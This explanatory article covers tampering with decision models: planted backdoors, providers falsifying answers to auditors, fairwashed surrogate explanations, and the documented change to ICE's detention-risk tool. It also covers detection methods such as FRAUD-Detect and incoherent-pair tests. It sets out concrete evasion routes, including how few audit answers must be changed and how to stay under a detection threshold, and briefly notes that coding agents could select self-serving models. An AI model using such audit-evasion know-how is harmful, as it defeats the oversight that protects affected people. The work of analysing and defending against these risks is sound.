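# Tampering with decision models to produce false answers and false justifications, and how it can be detected

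## What can be tampered with, by whom, and what undetectable means

A decision model is a computer model whose output decides a case or serves as an institution's stated reason for deciding it. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, public agencies use them to screen benefit claims, and US immigration officers have relied on a scoring tool when deciding whether to detain or release people. Many are built with machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical function to records of past cases that the institution then applies to new ones. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and is responsible for it. An auditor is an outside party that checks the model on behalf of a regulator, a court or the public.

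Tampering is a deliberate change to a model, its explanation or its answers that is concealed from the people who rely on them. Concealment is often easy because these people seldom see the model itself. For example, a refused borrower gets a letter, while a regulator gets documents and perhaps a chance to send test cases. Researchers in machine learning, law and cryptography have worked on the problem, but they sometimes use the same word to mean different things, especially "undetectable".

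### One loan application

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its argument with the example of Mr Smith, who applied to a bank for a loan and was refused. We will use his application as our example too.

Before Smith applies, the bank or a contractor collects training data on past borrowers: income, age, postcode, the sum lent, and a label for whether the borrower repaid. Anyone who controls part of this data can insert false records or change true ones, and anyone who controls the labels can mark good borrowers as bad. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists both kinds of control among the capabilities an attacker may have, along with control of the training source code, including its random number generator or a third-party library it calls.

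Developers usually train many models, with different settings and random starts, and keep one. Many equally accurate models can disagree about individual people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. One may approve Smith where another refuses him. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes soft manipulation, in which someone searches through plausible models for one that gives a wanted output, from hard manipulation, in which someone edits the parameters (weights) of a finished model. Hard manipulation requires access to the parameters, but anyone free to choose the model can carry out soft manipulation.

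Smith's form then becomes a row of numbers, which someone can also alter. The alteration can be tiny if the model contains a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs meeting a secret condition. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which changing the last few binary digits of the requested loan amount is enough to secure approval. The model turns the row into a score, say a 0.43 probability of repayment, and Smith fails because the bank's threshold is 0.5. A clerk or a line of code could have changed the threshold, or overwritten the score before it reached the loan officer.

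When Smith asks why, the bank runs an explanation method and sends him a sentence. The bank can choose the method and its settings. Some methods also give different results from one run to the next, so a provider can rerun them until they produce a suitable reason, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) note in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. The sentence can also be changed before it reaches him. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a financial assistant in which software between the model and the web page rewrites the explanation without changing the prediction.

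Some months later, an auditor sends the bank a batch of test applications, and the bank usually knows who sent them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider that uses this knowledge to change some of its answers to the auditor, while customers still get the model's real output.

### How a model's decision gets a reason

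Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough that reading the model explains its decisions. For other models, a provider needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Several types of these methods are in common use.

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a list of five rules, that someone fits to imitate a complex one and then shows in its place. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same output. If they agree on 940 of 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 94%, and for the other 60 the rules give the opposite of the verdict they received. Matching outputs also don't show that the two models use the same inputs. Where income and postcode are correlated, a surrogate that uses only income can closely match a model that uses only postcode.

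Feature attributions assign each input a share of the credit or blame for one decision. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of Smith's record, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP, the main alternative, compares Smith with a reference population and averages each feature's contribution to the score over the possible combinations of the other features. Both methods support statements such as "Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal".

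Gradient-based methods measure how fast the score changes as each input changes, which requires access to the model's internal calculations. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey, classifies them as feature-based explanations, along with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a result.

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision: Smith would have received the loan had his income been 10,000 euros higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these as a way to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. In the form that Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) give in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, the method searches for the record x′ that minimises

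λ · (f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

where x is Smith's actual record, f is the model's score and 1 means certain approval. The squared term pulls the search towards approval, the distance d keeps x′ close to the real Smith, and λ sets the balance between them. Someone has to choose λ and decide what "close" means. Is a year of age further than a thousand euros of income? The mathematics has no answer to that, and the explanation depends on it.

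Tools that nobody has tampered with can therefore disagree, sometimes widely. Goethals and colleagues show what several counterfactual methods returned for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the figure for other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including sex.

### False answers, false reasons and honest mistakes

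A false answer is an output that an untampered model would not have given. If someone edits the weights so that Smith's 0.61 becomes 0.43, his refusal is a false answer, whatever reason the bank gives for it. A false rationale misstates what produced the output but leaves the output unchanged. Goethals and colleagues imagine a bank that lends mainly to one demographic group without justification. It tells a refused applicant that double the income would have secured the loan, but omits that belonging to the other group would also have secured it. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such a provider to a club bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but gives them another reason.

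Detecting a false answer takes different evidence from detecting a false rationale. Running an untampered copy of the model on Smith's record exposes a false answer, because the copy returns a different output. If the output was genuine and only the rationale was false, the two outputs match and the test finds nothing. A provider can also give a false answer with a false rationale.

Neither idea has a precise boundary. Under predictive multiplicity, equally accurate models can disagree about Smith, so there may be no single answer that "an honest model" would have given. If half of those models refuse him and the bank picks one for that reason, it has deceptively steered the result through its choice of model, even though the model looks ordinary on its own.

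Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision generally has no unique true reason, even for an expert with full access, because every way of dividing credit among the inputs rests on assumptions that someone could reasonably have made differently. The bank's sentence about double the income may be a true statement about the model, so it is unclear what would make it a false rationale.

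The objection is right about rankings of reasons, but it does not apply to every claim. Le Merrer and Trédan count a model as legitimate only if changing a forbidden feature, with everything else held fixed, never changes its decision. By that standard, "your ethnicity played no part" is true or false of a given model, even when "your income mattered most" depends on the method used to rank reasons. A stated reason is called faithful when it reflects what actually produced the decision, and the clearest failures of faithfulness are denials of this testable kind. However, a model that never reads ethnicity can meet the standard while its decisions still track ethnicity through postcode.

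Models and their explanations can also be wrong without tampering. Lending models refuse some people who would have repaid. Bordt and colleagues describe a medical model trained on age and blood pressure, whose explanation points to age when the real cause of the disease is smoking, which nobody recorded. So a wrong output or an odd explanation is poor evidence of tampering by itself. Tampering requires intent and concealment, and evidence of those usually appears in records of what people did.

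### Who could tamper

The provider can tamper with more than anyone else can, including the data, the training, the choice of model, the threshold, the explanation and the replies to an auditor. Goethals and colleagues sort its possible motives into avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and raising profit. Fairwashing, which means making an unfair model appear fair with a misleading explanation, falls under avoiding liability. Le Merrer and Trédan add less sinister reasons for hiding a feature, such as guarding a trade secret or stopping customers from gaming the score. Penalties restrain a provider somewhat. Chou and colleagues assume that outright fabrication is risky where disclosure is compulsory, which makes changes that pass for routine "post-processing" or "model search" more attractive.

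An insider acts within the provider, perhaps against its wishes, and can usually reach only one stage. The person who issues explanations may have no authority over the model, as Goethals and colleagues observe, but can still choose which reason to give. A data scientist may control the choice of model and nothing after it. The motive might be a favour for a friend or a target set by a manager. Chou and colleagues also mention coding agents, AI programs that write and compare models, which could arrive at a self-serving model while optimising a simple metric. This would be a poor fit for the definition of tampering, since perhaps nobody intended it, but the effect on Smith would be the same.

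A supplier of the model or its training data can tamper with either one before the bank receives the model. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a company called Snoogle that trains a loan classifier for a bank, plants a backdoor, and then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that guarantees approval. Here the bank is a victim, and it may give an auditor sincere assurances about a model it does not really control.

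An outside intruder might gain access to the model's weights, or only to the software that displays explanations. The attacker in *When AI Persuades* changes only the wording of explanations to get people to accept incorrect outputs. An outsider with only a customer's access can still send queries and look for inputs that the model gets wrong.

### What an auditor can see and measure

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also includes the ability to train the model further in white-box access, and describes various grey-box arrangements between the two. It lists outside-the-box access separately, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Security writers,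 including NIST, use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what an attacker knows, while in auditing the terms describe the auditor's access.

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. It protects trade secrets, works on any kind of model, and yields evidence that an auditor can definitely attribute to the system. They concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions. Casper and colleagues reply in effect that queries cover too little of what a model might do, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases alone. Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger on tampering, because Cen and Alur's point about attribution holds only if the answers come from the model used on customers, and a dishonest provider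 can ensure that they don't.

Auditors often use queries to measure the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications to a bank, 200 from each of two groups, and the bank approves 120 from group A and 90 from group B. The rates are 0.60 and 0.45, so the gap is 0.15. If the auditor tolerates a gap of at most 0.10, the bank fails.

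A dishonest bank can pass by changing very few answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that it must change at least (gap − tolerance) × (size of the smaller group) answers, which here is 0.05 × 200, or 10 of the 400. Reporting ten of group A's approvals as refusals lowers that group's approval rate to 0.55 and the gap to exactly 0.10. If the bank exceeds the tolerance by only 0.01, it needs to change only two answers.

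The measure also fails to detect much of what could happen to Smith. It doesn't account for who would have repaid, and reversing one person's decision in a group of 200 changes it by only half a percentage point, so a bank could single him out and still pass without falsifying the result.

### Three meanings of "undetectable"

A test is any procedure that examines a model and reports "tampered" or "honest". Its advantage is the rate at which it reports "tampered" for tampered models minus the rate at which it does so for honest ones. A test with zero advantage is useless. Writers who call tampering undetectable may be making any of three claims about this advantage, and the claims differ greatly in strength.

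In the weakest sense, "undetectable" means that the audits in use miss the tampering. Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real defendants in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, purely by race, but ignored race on the artificial records that LIME generates. LIME's explanations then shifted the importance from race to irrelevant, invented features every time. An auditor who compared outcomes for the real defendants instead would have found a demographic parity gap of 1, the largest possible.

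Whether tampering is undetectable in this sense also depends on what the auditor receives. In Chou and colleagues' analysis, an auditor limited to black-box testing can't detect direct edits to a model, but one who has the training data and code can. Even that auditor can't detect that a model was picked from many candidates unless the developer had to register the search plan in advance.

A much stronger claim is that no efficient test can find the tampering, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues use "undetectable" in this sense and complain that earlier work used the word colloquially. They prove that a supplier can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient black-box test can find even one input on which it differs from the original. For certain simple kinds of network, they prove a similar result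 for white-box tests, in which the tester can see all the weights and training data. The proofs assume that particular mathematical problems are intractable. Cryptographers routinely rely on such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

The strongest claim of undetectability is that no test can do much better than guessing, however much computing power it uses, because tampered and honest models are statistically almost the same. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a result of this type in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage any test could have. If the distance is 0.01, an examiner given either kind of model with equal probability will guess right at most 50.5% of the time. The theorem covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input,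 whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range. The distance shrinks as the compression grows. Many loan models in use are built very differently, so the theorem does not cover them.

A proof of statistical closeness limits all tests, including efficient ones, but a limit on efficient tests does not extend to all tests. Each result supports one of the three claims, for one kind of model and one level of access, so the meaning of "undetectable" depends on the result. A biased model that evades LIME is not evidence that real banks use cryptographic concealment, and the cryptographic theorems do not make an ordinary edited model harder to detect.

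Even the strongest claim of undetectability covers only tests on the model itself. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the supplier runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. A bank could block this attack without having to recognise a backdoor if it supplied those numbers itself and could verify that the supplier used them.

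## A documented case: the US immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, changed a decision model's answers by editing its scoring rules. The model, called the Risk Classification Assessment, recommends whether officers should detain an arrested immigrant during the deportation case. From 5 June 2017, it could no longer recommend release. Lawsuits and records requests have since uncovered the scoring rules, data on individual cases and sworn testimony from an ICE official, so outsiders can trace much of what happened.

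### How the tool scored people

ICE piloted the tool in its Baltimore and Washington offices in 2012 and extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. Federal law requires ICE to detain some people, including those with certain convictions. In other cases ICE may choose whether to detain someone, and the Supreme Court has accepted such discretionary detention when it is based on the risk that the person will flee or endanger others. The tool scores each of those risks.

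Evans and Koulish published the rules in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) after a long legal fight to get them. The public safety score came mainly from criminal records. In the first version, a drink-driving charge that led to the arrest added 7 points, as many as a charge of intentional homicide. The flight risk score came mostly from an interview. Having no stable address added 2 points, and having a spouse or child with US citizenship took off 2.

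The tool converted each score into low, medium or high and looked up the pair in a table. It had four possible results: release, detention with a bond (a sum the person could pay to go free until the case ended), detention without bond, and "supervisor to determine", which was not a recommendation. An officer could record disagreement, and a supervisor then made the final decision. Supervisors had to justify overriding a recommendation, but not a decision the tool left to them.

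A hypothetical woman crossed the border without inspection in 2005 and has no criminal record. She has a lawyer, and she lives with her husband, a US citizen, at an address they have had for years. The 2012 version of the tool gave her −1 for living with family, −1 for the address, −2 for her husband's citizenship and −1 for the lawyer. Her total of −5 was just low enough to count as a low flight risk, and with a public safety score of 0, the tool recommended release. Without the lawyer, she would have scored −4, a medium risk, and the tool would have left the decision to a supervisor.

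In early 2013 the tool recommended release in only 0.8% of cases, although supervisors released 10% of people. But supervisors also detained more people without bond than the tool recommended, 76% compared with 47%.

### What ICE changed

Supervisors were overriding about a quarter of the recommendations in early 2013, and in January 2014 ICE revised the rules to reduce these overrides. Some changes made release easier for people with family ties and no criminal record, but others made it harder. ICE raised the severity of drug possession and lowered the maximum score that counted as "low" public safety risk from 4 to 3, so a single recent conviction for possession ruled out a release recommendation. Evans and Koulish found nothing in the records to suggest that people with low scores had later committed crimes. ICE had fitted the tool to what supervisors already did, so their later agreement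 with it was poor evidence that either assessed risk correctly.

In February 2015 ICE removed the bond option. It also dropped many of the measures of flight risk, including a history of absconding, and gave most of the weight to the date of entry. Anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 received 14 points, and 9 were enough to be rated a high flight risk. The cutoff date came from the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. The woman in the example, who arrived in 2005, scored −3 under these rules, and the tool still recommended releasing her.

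*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that ICE removed the tool's release option in June 2017. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases.

The scoring also seems to have become harsher. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (2020), Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, lawyers for detained immigrants, cite a scoring table that ICE produced in the litigation. On their reading, everyone who entered without inspection now gets the 14 points, whatever the date. If her other scores stayed the same, the woman's total rose from −3 to 11, a high flight risk, though nothing about her had changed.

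### The effect on releases

Hausman used a regression discontinuity in time, a method that compares cases just before and just after a sudden change. The mix of people ICE arrests usually shifts over months, so a jump in the results on one date suggests that something else changed then. The chance of release, with or without a bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%.

Officers largely followed the new recommendations. Before the change, they had rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention for many more people, but officers rejected those recommendations only slightly more often. Hausman found that supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release. In one study that Hausman cites, by contrast, judges using similar tools in criminal bail cases overrode more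 than half of the recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers, who answer to their supervisors, may lack the independence to do that.

On 6 June ICE emailed its field offices about the new version and told them that all recommendations would now comply with the president's executive orders. Some officers may have reacted to the email rather than to the recommendations, and a comparison of dates can't separate the two effects. Hausman also couldn't measure how much of the fall came from harsher flight-risk scores and how much from the changed recommendations. The cut in referrals may have mattered a good deal, because a supervisor with a referred case could release someone without overriding the tool's recommendation.

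### The New York figures

In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, filed a class action against ICE, alleging a steeper drop in releases. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Velesaca v. Decker*, they alleged that the New York office released about 47% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 3% afterwards.

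The judge's ruling, Hellerstein (2020), *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, gives the underlying counts. Before the change, the tool rated 874 people low on both risks, and ICE released 348 of them and set a bond for another 61. Afterwards, ICE released 9 of 322 such people and set a bond for 3. The complaint's 47% figure includes bonds, but its 3% figure apparently doesn't. The share released or given a bond fell from 47% to just under 4%.

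| Group | Released or given a bond before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions nationally, close to the change (Hausman) | about 10% | about 5% |
| All New York cases (Hellerstein) | 29% | under 2% |
| New York cases rated low on both risks (Hellerstein) | 47% | 4% |

The 47% is far above the national figure mainly because it covers only low-risk people, whom ICE had been most willing to release. It also comes from a single office, where the plaintiffs alleged that managers had adopted a blanket policy of refusing release. The New York figures average over several years before and after the change, so they include the effects of other events, such as the loss of the bond option in 2015, whereas the national estimate isolates the jump in June 2017. The two sets of figures are not fully independent, since Hausman also analysed the New York data for the plaintiffs.

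Some press coverage confused the tool's recommendations with ICE's decisions. The Washington Post's *A lawsuit against ICE reveals the danger of government-by-algorithm* reported that the algorithm had recommended releasing 47% of arrestees. That figure is the share of low-risk arrestees whom officials actually released or offered a bond.

### Tampering, or a policy that ICE did not announce

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, confirmed the change to journalists in 2018. In a statement quoted in Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention*, the department said ICE had removed the release recommendation "to better align" its processes with an executive order on border security. The order called for an end to releasing people while they waited for deportation proceedings.

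In court, ICE denied having a no-release policy. Its lawyers argued that a supervisor considered each person individually before making the final decision, and that most people the New York office arrested had convictions or pending charges (2,108 of 2,477 in fiscal year 2019). Hellerstein answered that this could explain a sharp fall in releases only if the share had risen sharply around 2017, which ICE had not claimed. He found the plaintiffs likely to prove that the policy existed, and ordered the New York office to stop using practices stricter than those before 6 June 2017. People did make the final decisions, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, so their review was a weak safeguard against a change in the tool.

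ICE changed the tool deliberately, so whether this was tampering depends on whether it concealed the change from people who relied on the tool. The executive order was public, and ICE told its own field offices what it had done. To that extent, this was an ordinary change of policy. But ICE did not announce it publicly, and detained people had no way to discover it. The Intercept reported that they got a basic form stating only that ICE had decided to detain them. Immigration judges, who can review a detention, did not see the tool's results either. Hausman describes such changes as "nontransparent" policy and suggests that agencies should make them openly, as with any other policy.

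The scoring is harder to defend than the missing release option. Officers who had read the email knew why the tool no longer recommended release. But a supervisor who saw "high flight risk" was reading a claim about a particular person, and the main review screen showed the risk level without the reasons for it. Evans and Koulish argue that the label had come to stand for an enforcement priority. Using the label this way is close to giving a false rationale, and the practice began with the 2015 revision, under President Obama.

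They also argue that the designers knew some scores overstated danger, because the tool left out the extra points for drink-driving and domestic violence when it set a detainee's security level. This is weaker evidence than they suggest. A drunk driver is much less dangerous in a cell than on the road, so the designers could have set both scores in good faith.

At least one fault looks like a simple mistake. ICE programmed the tool to treat violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not listed it as one. Evans and Koulish think the error may have denied thousands of people the chance of a bond.

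### How the change came to light

According to The Washington Post, immigration lawyers first noticed that ICE's decisions had changed, and civil rights groups then sought the records. The NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* says that ICE refused the NYCLU's request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, and that the NYCLU had to sue to get the data. In June 2018 Reuters reported that the tool no longer had a release option.

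Evans, Koulish and their colleagues asked the department for the algorithm in 2014, and it replied that it had no relevant records. They sued, and the two sides signed a settlement the day before Trump took office. Under the settlement, the researchers received more than 1,700 pages of rules, memos and training material, and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. They had also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors, but received none. Their records ended before June 2017, so they relied on Reuters for the final change.

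Outcome statistics worked well in this case because the change was large and sudden and ICE had recorded both the recommendations and the decisions. This check requires no access to the model, but someone has to get the data, which here took a lawsuit. It would probably miss a change that affected only a few people. A fall in releases is also not enough to establish whether the cause was new software, new instructions to officers or a different group of arrestees. The evidence about the software came from the department's confirmation and the scoring table.

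In November 2020, after the change had become public and months after the court's order, an ICE official testified that the New York office was still using the altered tool and taking its recommendations into account, as Belsher and colleagues told the court. The parties settled in 2022. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court, alleging that the office had released one person and offered no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Biden was president for most of that period. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that a judge again ordered ICE to comply.

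The change would have been technically easy to detect. The tool adds up points by fixed rules and involves no machine learning, and there is no sign that ICE disguised the change in the software. An auditor with black-box access could have quickly found the missing option by entering profiles of people with no criminal record and strong family ties and seeing that the tool never recommended release. An auditor who also had the scoring table could have seen the 14 points for entry without inspection. ICE kept outsiders from running either check by withholding access and records.

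## Giving a false explanation for an unchanged model

ICE altered the rules that produced its recommendations. A provider that is content with its model's decisions can instead leave the model unchanged and give a false account of how it works. Since the decisions are genuine, any evidence of the deception has to come from comparing the explanations with the decisions, or comparing the explanations given to different people.

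### Searching for a fair-looking surrogate

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" in *Fairwashing* (2019) and wrote a program, LaundryML, to show that a computer can do it systematically. In their main scenario, people who suspect discrimination (the "suing group") demand an explanation, and the company gives them a surrogate model. The surrogate is a rule list, a short series of if-then rules that a reader follows from the top until one applies.

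An honest search would look for a short list that matches the model's decisions as often as possible. LaundryML instead looks for lists that minimise

(1 − β) · error + β · gap + λ · K

where the error is the share of people for whom the list and the model disagree, the gap is the list's own demographic parity gap, and K is the number of rules. Raising β puts more weight on looking fair, and at β = 0 the search is honest. The program produced 50 lists for each setting, from which a company could take the most convenient. It needs only the model's decisions about the suing group, so someone with no access to the weights could run it.

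Aïvodji and colleagues tested it on two public datasets. The model for Adult Income, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the two groups are men and women. The model for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years, and the groups are defined by race. Both models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The researchers picked the list with the highest fidelity among those that showed less than half of the model's gap.

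| Dataset | Model's gap | Gap in the rule list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ran an auditing tool that ranks inputs by their influence. On Adult Income, sex was the second most influential input in the model but the least influential in the rule list. The rule list for COMPAS is much less convincing, since it is wrong for a quarter of the people whose outcomes it is supposed to explain.

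### What a smaller gap costs in fidelity

A surrogate can't show a smaller gap between groups than the model does without contradicting some of the model's decisions. Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 applicants in group A and 200 of 500 in group B, so the approval rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 0.20. The bank wants a rule list that shows a gap of 0.05. Each applicant on whom the list and the model disagree narrows the gap by at most 1/500, or 0.002. Narrowing it by 0.15 therefore takes at least 75 disagreements, so the list's fidelity is at most 925 out of 1,000, or 92.5%. The same arithmetic applies to a bank that falsifies its answers to an auditor.

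For two groups of equal size, the highest possible fidelity is 1 − (true gap − shown gap)/2. It is higher if the groups are unequal, because each person in the smaller group changes that group's rate more. By this formula, reducing the gap on Adult Income required the list to differ from the model for at most 3.6% of people, but it differed for 9.2%. On COMPAS, the figures are 4.5% and 25.2%. Most of the disagreement must have had another cause, probably that a few rules can't reproduce a random forest.

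An honest rule list has that problem too, so low fidelity is poor evidence of fraud. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, examined the trade-off on four datasets, with four kinds of model, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of unfairness. They looked for surrogates with less than half of the model's unfairness. Their logistic regression surrogates, which add up weighted inputs to get a probability, kept fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on data about Taiwanese credit card customers. Surrogates of the same type with no fairness constraint did only slightly better. The credit card result is the least impressive because the models' demographic parity gap was only about 0.03 to begin with.

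These figures give an auditor no useful fidelity threshold. On one dataset, 81% may be close to the highest fidelity an honest surrogate can reach, while on another a fairwashed surrogate reaches 96%.

An auditor may not be able to expose an explanation tailored to one suing group by testing it on a second group that the provider had never seen. In the 2021 experiments, the surrogates achieved similar fidelity and similar gaps on people whom the researchers had set aside, and only a fraction showed a large drop. A fairwashed surrogate is in effect a model trained to be fair, so the techniques that help honest developers make fairness carry over to new people would also help a dishonest provider.

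The explanations also often transferred to other models, though in some combinations they did not. On Adult Income, a surrogate that matched a neural network on 95% of people matched three other types of model on 93% to 95%. Some transfer is unsurprising, because models trained on the same records tend to agree with one another. But a provider may therefore be able to replace its model and keep the old false explanation without a noticeable fall in fidelity.

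Aïvodji and colleagues suggest instead measuring the range of gaps among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. On Adult Income the range was wider than on COMPAS, so a provider had more room to mislead. An auditor can use the range to judge how easy fairwashing would be, but not whether anyone did it.

### Comparing errors between groups

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed a detection method called FRAUD-Detect, which examines where a surrogate makes its errors. The invented figures below show the method applied to the bank in the example above, with one honest rule list and one fairwashed one.

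| | Honest list, group A | Honest list, group B | Fairwashed list, group A | Fairwashed list, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's approvals that the list also approves | 270 of 300 | 180 of 200 | 240 of 300 | 180 of 200 |
| Model's refusals that the list approves | 20 of 200 | 30 of 300 | 10 of 200 | 45 of 300 |
| Approval rate in the list | 58% | 42% | 50% | 45% |

The honest list shows a gap of 0.16, although the true gap is 0.20. When a surrogate has the same error rates in both groups, its gap equals the true gap multiplied by (T − F), where T is the share of the model's approvals that it reproduces and F is the share of refusals that it turns into approvals. Here the surrogate's gap is 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16. Shamsabadi and colleagues use this relationship to prove that an imperfect surrogate will make an unfair model look somewhat fairer even if its error rates are the same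 in both groups, so an auditor can't treat a smaller gap as proof of deceit.

The fairwashed list has a fidelity of 86.5%, not far below the honest list's 90%, but it wrongly refuses more people in group A and wrongly approves more in group B. FRAUD-Detect takes T, F and their complements for each group and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The divergence is the sum of p · ln(p/q), where p is a rate in one group and q is the same rate in the other. It is 0 for the honest list and about 0.095 for the fairwashed one. If the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed. The auditor needs the suing group's data, the decisions they received and the ability to query the surrogate, but does not need access to the model itself.

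The researchers tried this on the COMPAS, Adult Income and bank marketing datasets, with four kinds of model and two kinds of surrogate. The divergence rose as the surrogates became more misleading. When decision trees explained a random forest on COMPAS, halving the visible gap quadrupled the divergence. The largest differences between honest and fairwashed surrogates exceeded 0.6.

A provider that knows about the test can search for a surrogate that keeps the divergence just under the threshold. For one COMPAS model with a true gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 was useless, because a high-fidelity surrogate with no gap could pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that could pass had a gap of 0.107. The provider could therefore still hide half of the true gap, although Shamsabadi and colleagues present this result as evidence that the method is robust. A lower threshold would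 restrict the provider further, but it would also flag more surrogates from honest providers. Those surrogates may imitate the model better for one group than for the other, so the auditor has to estimate how uneven their errors usually are.

An auditor who knows each person's group and decision can answer the original question more simply, by calculating the model's gap of 0.20 without looking at the explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue more generally that tests of explanations tend to make the explanations redundant, and that examiners would do better to test the decisions. FRAUD-Detect is still useful for gathering evidence that a provider tried to mislead the people who asked for a reason.

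### One refusal, one reason

Most people receive a reason for a single decision, which is much easier to fake. The surrogate has to match only one outcome, so making it look fair no longer reduces its fidelity. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this in 2019 on 2,634 women whom the Adult Income model had classed as low earners and whose most similar neighbours in the data showed a gap above 0.05. With the strongest weight on fairness, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that gave the same outcome as the model and showed no gap among those neighbours.

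Le Merrer and Trédan use the bouncer problem to ask whether a person who receives a decision can detect such a trick. Their dishonest provider decides with a model that uses a forbidden feature. It then builds a second model that uses only permitted features and gives this person the same answer, and it explains the second model instead. Suitable models are plentiful, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models on the permitted features agree with any given decision. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a person with only one decision and one explanation can't tell this provider from an honest one.

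Le Merrer and Trédan give the example of a club that admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. A disguised 62-year-old is refused and told that the club doesn't admit people in disguise. This reason fits everything she can check. If she then sees a disguised 49-year-old walk in, she knows the reason was false. The two guests have the same permitted features but got opposite decisions, which they call an incoherent pair. A model that uses a forbidden feature always produces at least one such pair among its possible inputs.

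Finding a pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German credit data and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden features. They replaced these features in one applicant's record with another applicant's and checked whether the decision changed. It did so in 4.25% of trials when they swapped all four, and in 0.27% when they swapped only sex and marital status. At those rates, a tester needs about 160 and 2,555 pairs respectively for a 99.9% chance of finding a contradiction. (Le Merrer and Trédan give these numbers for 99% confidence, but they match 99.9%.)

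A refused borrower is unlikely to send a bank 160 applications, and the bank could block someone who tried. People could pool their cases instead, if they were willing to share details of their savings and jobs. Finding no contradiction would not prove the provider honest, because the untested pairs might contain one and a provider that recognises the test can falsify its answers.

### Justifying almost any decision

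A reason can also be a true statement that has nothing to do with the model. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) describes a hypothetical provider that defends risk scores by citing public records. For each justification, the provider names up to two or three facts about a defendant and points out that people who share them reoffended significantly more often, or less often, than defendants overall. It can't mention race, sex or age. The defendant can confirm the claim in the records.

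This method is weak because the provider can try every combination of facts and keep whichever suits the decision. Some combinations will pass a test of statistical significance by chance. Others reflect real differences, but one person can belong both to a group that reoffends often and to one that seldom does. The defendant sees only one test and doesn't know how many the provider ran.

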